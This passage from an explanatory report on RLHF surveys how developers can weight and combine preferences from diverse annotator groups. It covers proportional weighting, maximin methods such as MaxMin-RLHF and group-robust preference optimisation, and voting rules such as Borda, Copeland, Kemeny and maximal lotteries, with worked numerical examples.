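The table shows both kinds of proportionality applied to the two-group example, with a target population of 70% A and 30% B and no drift penalty.

| Method | How often the model gives the new response | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional weights, people report utilities | Never | 0 |
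| Proportional weights, pooled comparisons | Always | −0.5 |
| Proportional outcomes, people choose without error | 70% | −0.35 |
| Proportional outcomes, people choose as in the Bradley–Terry model | 51.7% | −0.26 |

The last row differs from the one above it because Kim and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it. If people sometimes choose against their preferences, the method uses the 51.7% vote share as the size of group A.

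Proportional outcomes make sense for questions of taste. If 30% of people like jazz, a chatbot that recommends music to strangers could reasonably suggest jazz 30% of the time. Proportional outcomes make less sense when one response is much better for the people who need it. In the college-aid example, the chatbot would leave out the Pell Grant in 70% of its answers, so a poor student would hear about it only by chance. On factual questions, the model would assert a misconception as often as annotators preferred it.

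### Which population counts

Whether the pool of 85 and 15 is skewed depends on the target population. If 85% of the college chatbot's customers belong to A and 15% to B, the pool matches them exactly and the new response wins. If the target is the public, the standard response wins. Two developers can therefore count everyone equally, sample their target populations accurately, and still train opposite behaviour.

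One argument for matching the weights to a model's users is that they read the responses and bear most of the direct consequences. A company can also measure its user base. But who uses a product depends on its price, its languages and how well earlier versions worked. If the chatbot serves group B badly and some members leave, B's weight falls in the next round of training, and the chatbot is likely to serve the remaining members worse.

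Citizens of a country are a more stable target, and a census records how many belong to each group. This target suits a system that a government provides, but it suits a chatbot with users around the world less well. Matching the American population gives no weight to anyone abroad, while matching the world population gives Americans only about 4%. The choice matters if preferences vary by region, as they did in PRISM. The model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants than it did overall.

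The widest target is everyone the model affects, including people who never use it. If a landlord asks a chatbot to draft an eviction letter, the tenant has a large stake in what it writes. This target best fits the moral reason for representation but is the hardest to apply. No census lists the people a model affects, so the developer cannot calculate each group's share. The model also affects some people much more than others, which makes it harder to defend counting everyone equally.

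### Demographic categories as proxies for values

Sampling weights match categories such as age and education, but the aim is to match preferences. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Eckman and colleagues state that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics it uses are related to the labels people give. For example, if A and B have the same mix of ages, weighting by age leaves A at 0.85.

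Weighting by a relevant category can still leave most of the skew in place. Suppose the developer cannot record who belongs to A or B and weights by education instead. Graduates make up 80% of the annotators but 40% of the public. Group B makes up 13% of the graduate annotators and 23% of the others, or 15% of the whole pool. Weighting raises B's share to 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 23% = 19%. This is still below B's 30% share of the public, because the non-graduates who sign up for online annotation are better off than non-graduates in general. A's weight falls only from 0.85 to 0.81, and the new response still wins.

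Opinion polling suggests that this problem is common. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) examined surveys of people who had volunteered online, as annotators usually do. It compared the surveys with 24 benchmarks and found that even the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of characteristics to weight on mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political characteristics to the basic demographic ones reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 percentage points.

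According to Pew Research Center, demographic weighting alone barely changed the balance between Republicans and Democrats in these samples. Increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3 points. Pew also cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it.

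These surveys did not involve AI training, and the size of the bias may differ for judgements of chatbot responses. Still, the results suggest that a developer should ask annotators about attitudes related to the task as well as their age and education. Developers can weight by religion or party because good national surveys supply the population shares, but few such surveys cover attitudes to how a chatbot should answer.

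Matching on more characteristics also makes a representative panel harder to find. With seven attributes and a 10% tolerance, the largest panel that Sana and colleagues could form from 1,394 annotators had 145 members. Some annotators may withhold or misreport their characteristics, which makes the weights wrong in ways the developer cannot see.

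## The view that the worst-served group should come first

A group with 3% of the people has little influence even in a sample that matches the population exactly. Egalitarians consider this too little to protect people who keep losing, so they use maximin, which picks the response whose worst-served group does best. In the two-group example, the new response leaves group B at −4, while the standard response leaves both groups at 0, so maximin keeps the standard response. The size of group B doesn't affect this choice, which would be the same if B made up 3% of people or 0.03%.

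The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for maximin, the rule that puts the worst-served group first. Like Harsanyi, he imagined people choosing without knowing who they were, but he thought they would protect themselves against the worst position instead of maximising their average prospects. Maximin also protects people who lose on prompt after prompt, for whom the long-run case for averages fails. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) applies this concern to training, stating that the way developers construct the learning objective should not systematically disadvantage any preference group.

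Rawls was concerned with people's life prospects under a society's basic institutions. Maximin applied to rewards identifies the group the model serves worst, which may be well off in every other way. In the college-aid example, the poorer students are both badly served and badly off. If the worst-served users were wealthy people with unusual tastes, Rawls's argument would give a developer little reason to put them first.

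### Why pooling fits a small, distinctive group worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the mismatch between a pooled reward model and the reward model that would fit one group alone:

mismatch ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share) / (4D)

The mismatch is the distance between the two models' parameters, and D is a limit on the size of the features that describe each response. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the difference between the group's choice probabilities and those of a reference group, minus the largest such difference for any other group.

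With only two groups, ε is the difference between their figures. Group A chooses the new response 73.1% of the time and group B 1.8% of the time, so ε is 0.713. The pooled figure of 51.7% is 0.7 × 0.713 = 0.50 from B's figure but only 0.3 × 0.713 = 0.21 from A's. Each group's distance from the pooled figure is proportional to the other group's share, so the smaller group gets the worse fit. However, shrinking an already small group makes little difference to its fit. Going from 30% of the population to 1% raises the factor (1 − share) only from 0.70 to 0.99.

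A second theorem extends the bound to the trained policy. It compares the pooled policy with the best policy for the group alone and gives a lower bound on the group's shortfall. This bound rises with the same two quantities and as the drift penalty weakens.

The proof assumes that one group stands out from the rest. If two minorities are equally far from the majority, and no further from each other than from the majority, ε is zero or negative for both. The bound then gives no information, even though pooling may serve both minorities badly.

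No single reward function can match groups that want different things, whatever weights it uses, and Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for this reason. Their bound shows which group's preferences are matched least well when feedback is pooled. Justifying maximin requires a separate moral premise, which they take from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory.

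### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into clusters by their choices, so it needs a record of who gave each label but no demographic data. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model per cluster.

1. **Assign annotators.** Each annotator joins the cluster whose reward model makes their recorded choices most probable. If one model gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, the choices are 29 times as probable under the first.
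2. **Refit the reward models.** Each cluster's model trains on its members' comparisons. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation–maximization, a standard method for estimating hidden categories.
3. **Find the worst-served cluster.** The algorithm calculates the current policy's average reward for each cluster and picks the lowest.
4. **Train for that cluster.** It updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual drift penalty, and returns to step 3.

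The average in step 3 covers all prompts, so a cluster can lose on one prompt and make up for it on another.

### Early tests and a later replication

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other cared about, so one review could please both.

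The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering step placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

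The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the first group's figure and then the second's. In the bottom row, the second group is the minority.

| Training | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
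| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 percentage points for the second group and did no worse for the first. However, its reward models appear to have come from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the second group's gain is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

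A later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), found that the method works less well when the worst-served group is also small. It repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. The minority's results got worse as its share fell, and they came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Each group's reward model is learned only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is inaccurate, and training then concentrates on raising the wrong reward.

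SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, assumes that groups care about some of the same traits in responses. It uses everyone's comparisons to learn how responses score on a small number of traits, and each group's own comparisons to learn how much that group values each trait. It keeps the maximin objective. In tests of sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%, and it helped most when the minority was small. If the groups care about none of the same traits, it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

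### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

A developer can also pursue the worst-served group without reward models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* uses a group's training loss as the measure of how badly the model serves it. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group with probability equal to its share of the data, then draw one of its comparisons and calculate the loss.
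2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, multiplying the update by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups coming up less often. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.9 and 0.4. With η at 0.1, the ratio of their weights grows to about 2.7 to 1 after 20 steps, which gives the first group 73% of the weight. Its share keeps growing until the policy's losses on the two groups are equal.

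In synthetic tests with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. When the groups differed only in size, reweighting them by size did nearly as well. The method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

Another test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The method improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. It did this by giving more weight to two countries on which the model had performed badly before preference training.

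In this method, each prompt states the annotator's group, so the model can give different groups different answers. The paper proves that the ideal policy is the same with or without the worst-group objective, because every group can have the answers that suit it. The weights matter only when the model has too little capacity or data to learn all the groups' preferences. The survey result is therefore evidence that reweighting helps a model learn each group's preferences more evenly, but it does not test what happens when disagreeing groups must share one answer.

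### A high loss can mean noisy labels

The paper acknowledges that one group's preferences may be harder to learn. Even a perfect model has some loss on a group whose members choose inconsistently, because it cannot predict random choices with certainty. In the two-group example, a model that knew both groups' choice probabilities exactly would have an average loss of 0.58 on A and 0.09 on B. The algorithm would then shift weight to A, whose preferences are weaker, even though the model serves neither group badly.

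If both groups must share one set of scores, the worst-group loss is lowest when the two responses score the same. Each group's loss is then 0.69, and scoring either response higher raises the loss for one group. The policy therefore keeps the starting model's odds between the two responses, however much B stands to lose. Maximin applied to rewards would instead choose the standard response.

Careless annotators can cause the same deadlock. Suppose group A labels carefully and a third group clicks at random. The random group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives both responses in a pair the same score, so a model trained on the worst-group objective learns nothing from A about that pair.

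MaxMin-RLHF has a related weakness. Annotators who click at random fit best in a cluster whose reward model gives every response nearly the same score. If that cluster has the lowest average reward, training for it changes almost nothing, because no response scores much better than another. A result from Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that this is a real risk. They show that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most widely over responses. A group's ideal policy can look like this because the group is nearly indifferent or because its labels are noisy. Their analysis also implies that distinguishing the worst-served group from the next-worst takes many more comparisons when the two groups' entropies are close. Halving the gap can multiply the extra comparisons needed by 16.

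One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve on that group alone. The objective then depends on how much worse the shared model is for each group than a model made for that group. In the two-group example, this moves the score difference from 0 to about −0.7, which favours the standard response. With group A and the random clickers, it moves the difference to 0.48, about halfway to A's true value of 1.

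Brodkey and colleagues take a similar approach with utilities, measuring each group's result against the best fixed policy for that group, so a group that no policy could please does not automatically get priority. But the developer has to estimate the best result each group could have had, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how many comparisons the group supplies. Under their guarantee, a group one-tenth the size requires about ten times as much total data for the same accuracy.

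### A family of rules from minimum to maximum

Developers do not have to choose between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study rules that combine people's rewards as follows:

combined reward = (1/α) × log(average over people of e^(α × reward))

At α = 0 the rule is defined as the plain average. The result approaches the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards infinity. Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms, including symmetry, or impartiality between persons, and the Pigou–Dalton principle. In its usual form, this principle supports transfers from better-off to worse-off people as long as the two do not change places. It rules out positive values of α because they favor inequality.

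In the two-group example, the standard response scores 0 at every α. The new response scores 0 when

0.7 × e^α + 0.3 × e^(−4α) = 1

The solution is α ≈ 0.23, excluding α = 0, where the formula does not apply. The new response wins only above that value. The average, the minimum and every rule between them keep the standard response, so a developer who follows any of them need not settle the dispute in this case. The views favor different responses when B has less to lose. The table keeps A's gain at 1 and varies B's loss.

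| B's loss | Average utility of the new response | The new response wins if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | +0.67 | −12 |

At α = −1, for example, the developer rejects the new response if B would lose 1 but accepts it if B would lose 0.1. Under strict maximin, the developer rejects it in every row.

### Small groups, large losses and redrawn boundaries

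Maximin ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose one response is worth 3 to group A and 0 to group B, and another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. If the model gives the first response a quarter of the time, both groups get 0.75, which is the best result for the worst-served group. A weighted sum would reach the same point with weights of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. B therefore has three times A's weight, whether it makes up 30% of people or 0.3%. If A makes up 70% of people and B 30%, always giving the first response would raise average utility from 0.75 to 2.1.

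In this example, B gets more weight because even its favourite response is worth little to it. The same feature can make maximin impose large losses on many people for the sake of a small gain to a few. If one response gives 99% of people 10 and the rest 1, and another gives everyone 1.1, maximin chooses the second. Each person in the majority loses 8.9 so that each person in the minority can gain 0.1. (These comparisons also depend on where each group's zero lies.)

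A rule that follows the lowest value also gives individuals a strong incentive to misreport. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators use percentages to state how strongly they favour each of two answers. One annotator reports 60% for the first answer, and all the others report 20%. The minimum rule takes the lowest percentage for each answer and rescales the two to total 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone annotator exaggerates to 87%, the first answer gets 60%, as that person wanted. The exaggeration works however many other annotators there are. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect their reports have on others, which would remove the incentive but would be unusual in feedback collection.

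The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose a new response is worth +0.5 on average to one group and +0.3 to another, compared with a standard response worth 0. Maximin picks the new response. Now suppose two-thirds of the second group value it at +1 and the other third at −1.1, which averages +0.3. If the developer treats these two parts as separate groups, the lowest value becomes −1.1 and maximin picks the standard response, although nobody's preferences have changed.

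Splitting a group can never raise the lowest average for a given response, because at least one part must be at or below the old average. If the developer keeps splitting until each person is a group, a single objector can block any change from the standard response. Merging groups can never lower the lowest average, but it can hide people who lose badly. Clustering annotators by their choices does not avoid the problem, because the developer still picks the number of clusters. Splitting a group into two parts with identical preferences does not change the lowest average, but it would double that group's influence under a rule that gives every group equal weight.

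### How far the egalitarian view can answer these objections

A defender can replace strict maximin with a negative but finite α, which takes account of how many people lose as well as how much. Suppose a new response is worth +1 to 99% of people. Under averaging, the response is preferred unless the other 1% lose more than 99 each. Under maximin, it is rejected if they lose anything at all. At α = −1, it is rejected if they lose more than about 4.2 each. If only one person in 10,000 loses, that limit rises to just 8.8, so a tiny group with a large loss can still decide the outcome. A developer would therefore need good estimates of large losses, which are hard to get from comparisons.

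*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* offers a compromise that limits a small group's influence. It adds the ordinary weighted loss, multiplied by 1 − χ, to the worst-group loss, multiplied by χ. Each group has a guaranteed minimum weight, and only the fraction χ can move between groups. If groups A and B have ordinary weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and χ is 0.2, B's weight can vary only between 0.24 and 0.44. A group with 0.1% of the ordinary weight could never get more than about 20% of the total. The paper leaves the choice of χ for each application to future work.

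Developers can also protect only groups above a minimum size. The replication by Mukherjee and colleagues gives a statistical reason for this, because a maximin objective does little for a group whose preferences the developer cannot estimate. But a statistical cutoff can fall as developers collect more data or use better methods, and it gives no moral reason to ignore smaller groups. A cutoff also makes it matter more how developers draw group boundaries. With a 5% minimum, a group with 8% of the population can decide the outcome, but if the developer records it as two groups of 4%, neither is protected.

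## The view that a voting rule should replace weights on strength of preference

Averaging and maximin both depend on how much each group gains or loses, which comparisons measure poorly. On another view, developers should use only the order in which people rank the responses, and combine the rankings with a voting rule chosen for its known properties. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that ad hoc ways of merging feedback may marginalise some of the people affected, and that social choice theory already has better tools.

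The main proposal adds a voting step to RLHF. Several annotators rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on the merged ranking. In a variant, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate each response, simulates ratings for a representative sample of people, and combines the simulated ratings. In both versions, the developer has to choose the rule for combining judgments openly.

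A voting rule removes weights on strength of preference but not weights on people. In a pool of 85 annotators from A and 15 from B, A has 85% of the votes, so the developer still has to correct the sample. Voting theorists usually require anonymity, which means swapping two people's ballots cannot change the result. This forbids giving anyone's vote extra weight, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether developers should give more experienced annotators more weight. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) also expect that developers may need to adjust the weights of stakeholder groups at each stage of development.

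### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can have every property one might want. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it has four requirements:

1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The result is a consistent ranking, so if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c.
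3. If everyone ranks a above b, so does the result.
4. Whether the result puts a above b depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking follows one person's strict preferences whatever anyone else wants.

The theorem shows that a developer has to give up at least one of the requirements, not that every way of combining preferences is arbitrary or unfair. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers usually give up the fourth. Pooled training already breaks that requirement: in the earlier three-response example, adding response c moved b above a. The theorem does not apply when a prompt has only two responses, because a majority vote then meets every requirement.

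Arrow's theorem doesn't favour voting over averaging, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. If a developer knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, ranking responses by average utility would satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. Independence would hold because the utility of a third response has no effect on the averages of the two being compared.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

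In the three-response example, 55% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 45% rank them b, c, a. The table shows the results of applying three well-known rules to these rankings.

| Rule | How it ranks responses | Result | Follows the majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | By average share of votes against the other responses | b, a, c | No |
| Copeland | By number of other responses beaten in a majority vote | a, b, c | Yes |
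| Kemeny | By choosing the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's rankings | a, b, c | Yes |

Response a beats both b and c by 55 to 45, so it has two Copeland wins, while b has one and c has none. For Kemeny, the ranking a, b, c disagrees with 45% of people about a and b and with 45% about a and c, a total of 0.90 disagreements per person. The ranking b, a, c has a total of 1.00. Response a is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other response in a majority vote. Copeland and Kemeny always pick the Condorcet winner when one exists, but Borda may not.

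Respecting the majority can lower average utility. If each person's utilities for their first, second and third choices are 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.725 for b and 0.55 for a. The 55% who prefer a lose only 0.5 each if b wins, while the 45% who prefer b lose 1 each if a wins. Borda uses a response's position in people's rankings as a rough sign of how much they like it, which the majority rules do not. But if the 55% value b at only 0.1, the averages become 0.55 for a and 0.505 for b, and Borda still picks b because the rankings are the same.

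Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, which can stand for responses x, y and z.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 4 | x, z, y |
| 9 | y, z, x |
| 4 | z, x, y |
| 2 | z, y, x |

A majority of 12 to 11 prefers response x to y, a majority of 13 to 10 prefers y to z, and a majority of 15 to 8 prefers z to x. These majorities form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Borda puts z first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, puts x first. Kemeny puts y first, and Copeland gives a three-way tie. Kemeny also breaks the independence requirement, because it ranks y above x although x would win a vote between those two alone.

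If a developer chooses a voting rule for its properties, part of the dispute about weights becomes a dispute about which axioms the rule should satisfy. A developer who thinks majorities should prevail can rule out Borda, but needs further reasons to choose among Copeland, Kemeny and the many other rules that respect majorities.

### When the reward model has to generalise

A voting rule ranks options that people have voted on, whereas a reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. It does this by scoring features of the responses, and the restriction can break properties that the voting rule would otherwise have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested two axioms:

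- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model scores it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some possible set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model ranks the responses in that order.

They prove that fitting such a model with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both.

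A Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a preference that all annotators share. Suppose 70% of annotators value length and clarity equally, while 30% want short responses and do not care about clarity. Three responses have length and clarity of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), measured relative to the third. The 70% rank them in that order and the 30% in reverse. The fit puts equal gaps of 0.58 between successive scores. The first two responses differ only in length, so length gets a weight of 0.58. That weight also accounts for the whole gap between the second and third responses, so clarity gets a weight of zero. Now take a fourth response with length −1 and clarity 2. Both groups value it 1 unit more than the third response, but the model scores it 0.58 lower.

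Nobody had compared the fourth response during training, but Ge and colleagues prove that the model can rank a pair wrongly even when every annotator has judged it and they all agree. Their proof uses pairs of almost identical responses. The order of these pairs barely affects the loss, so the comparisons that annotators disagree on determine the fit.

Training on majority votes instead of individual labels gives pairwise majority consistency, but it can violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that this is true of every rule that uses only the direction of each majority when rewards are linear in this way. It is true even of the Kemeny rule when it is limited to rankings the model can produce.

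Another proposed method is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can go first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most Copeland wins, then fills each later place in the same way. The result satisfies both axioms and always puts first any response that a majority ranks first. The number of small optimisation problems a computer must solve to find it grows with the square of the number of responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach that deletes some majority preferences to break cycles. The paper claims that this approach satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one.

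Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that Pareto optimality also fails for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. For linear rewards, and under some further assumptions, they show that training with the ordinary loss does satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart. Even then, the model can violate pairwise majority consistency.

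All of these results are mathematical, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues say that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is rare when there are many annotators. They think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another should not score higher.

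### Losses that implement a chosen rule

Methods built from optimisation problems fit poorly into ordinary training, which adjusts a model by small steps along the slope of a loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose smooth losses for particular voting rules instead. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the response the annotator chose minus its score for the other one, and σ the logistic function. The losses for one comparison are

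Bradley–Terry: log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

Soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/τ)

Soft Copeland: −tanh(k × (σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (m/2) × Δ²

The number τ sets how sharply a loss changes near Δ = 0, k sets how quickly the Copeland curve flattens, and m sets a penalty on large gaps between scores.

The soft Kemeny loss limits how much one disagreement can add to the total loss. With τ = 1, if the model scores the rejected response higher by 5, the Bradley–Terry loss is 5.01 and the soft Kemeny loss is 0.993. If the gap is 10, the Bradley–Terry loss rises to about 10, but the soft Kemeny loss stays just below 1. As τ shrinks, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each comparison the model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. Minimising the total loss then minimises the number of disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. An and colleagues prove this for the rankings that the reward model can produce.

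The case for the soft Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, it gives the higher score to the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss does the same, yet it produces Borda when one set of scores has to fit many pairs. When the penalty m is strong, the gaps between scores stay small, where the tanh curve is nearly straight. The soft Copeland loss then also reproduces Borda and puts b first in the three-response example. When the penalty is weak and the curve is sharp, each pair counts in proportion to its majority margin, which is Kemeny's objective. Copeland counts a win of 51 to 49 as much as one of 99 to 1.

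Developers already have a simpler way to implement Copeland. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many of them replace the labels for each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. If the reward model can assign any score to each response, training it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss then ranks responses by Copeland wins. This method requires several annotators per pair.

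An and colleagues include a table of which axioms each rule satisfies. All three rules respect unanimity and violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only Copeland and Kemeny always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. The table lists the linear version of Kemeny as respecting unanimity, which Ge and colleagues had already disproved.

The experiments used five, seven or nine invented options with known vote shares, and the reward model was one adjustable number per option. The Bradley–Terry loss failed to find the Copeland winner in cyclic and nearly tied cases. The soft Copeland loss usually found it when the majorities were stable, but this does not distinguish Copeland from Kemeny, since both rules pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The soft Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. When the experimenters mixed groups with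 different utilities, the soft Kemeny loss always chose the Condorcet winner, while Bradley–Terry often did not.

An and colleagues did not train a language model or use human labels. When the majorities are consistent, no finite set of scores minimizes the soft Kemeny loss, because widening all the gaps between scores always lowers it further. This would likely make it harder to train a policy, which depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order of the scores. A developer would have to limit the gaps by some means other than the loss.

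### Choosing a lottery over responses

A reward model gives every response one score, so it has to break a cycle somewhere. A developer can avoid this by choosing probabilities for the responses instead of ranking them. The best-known method, the maximal lottery, is based on a game in which two players each pick a response to the same prompt, possibly at random. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities with which a player never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

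In the 23-person example, the maximal lottery gives x with probability 3/11, y with probability 7/11 and z with probability 1/11. Against y, x wins by one vote and z loses by three, so the lottery's average margin is 3/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 3 = 0. Its average margins against x and z are also zero.

Nash learning uses a learned model of people's preferences between pairs of responses to train a language model towards the solution of a game between two policies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that this solution is the maximal lottery. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has the policy repeatedly compete against a mixture of its current and initial versions, proves that this method converges for simple policies, and tests it on text summaries. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simpler method, in which the policy plays against itself,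 may be unstable, and proposes a more stable version.

Unlike Borda, maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies of a response, but near-copies can still shift the probabilities. The lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the three-response example the 55% always get response a.

### When annotators misreport their preferences

A voting rule can reward people for misreporting what they want. Under Borda, b wins the three-response example if everyone answers truthfully. The 55% who prefer a can make a win instead by ranking b last, which in practice means choosing c whenever they see b and c together. Response a then averages 55%, c 50% and b 45%.

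If the other 45% respond by falsely putting c first, c averages 72.5% and wins. They gain from this second lie because they prefer c to a. But everyone in both groups prefers b to c, so the two lies together leave everyone worse off than if both groups had told the truth.

Copeland and Kemeny prevent this contest, because a majority ranks response a first and neither group can change the result to its advantage. Both can still be manipulated when majority preferences form a cycle. In the 23-person example, Kemeny picks y, the last choice of the four people who rank the responses z, x, y. If those four claim to prefer x to z, x beats both y and z by 12 to 11 and wins. The same false ranking raises x's probability in the maximal lottery from 27% to 100%.

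No voting rule entirely solves the problem of misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner and three or more options can win, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. People usually need to know how others will answer to gain this way, and annotators rarely do. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance, just as security engineers avoid relying on secrecy.

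Restricting the question can help prevent strategic misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three annotators rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves 3 and the other two give it 6. If the developer takes the average, the first annotator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether the first annotator reports 3 or 0. Under the median, an annotator who wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own can never do better than tell the truth.

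### What a vote of 70 to 30 leaves out

In the two-group example, 70% of people prefer the new response, so Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all choose it, even though the standard response has the higher average utility. They would choose it no matter how much group B lost.

Defenders of voting can reply that asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. If a developer averages reported utilities, group A can reverse the result by reporting +1.8 instead of +1, because 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 4 is just above zero. Group B can then report a larger loss. If the scale runs from −5 to +5 and everyone reports the most extreme value on their side, the average is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2, and the new response wins, as it would in a vote.

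The risk of exaggeration depends on who the annotators are. Organised groups in a public consultation have a clear reason to overstate their preferences. Paid annotators who label a few hundred pairs for a company may have little interest in how the model turns out, although *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites research in which selfish workers misreport to increase their influence or pay. If most annotators answer honestly, a vote discards useful information about strength of preference when there is little exaggeration to prevent.

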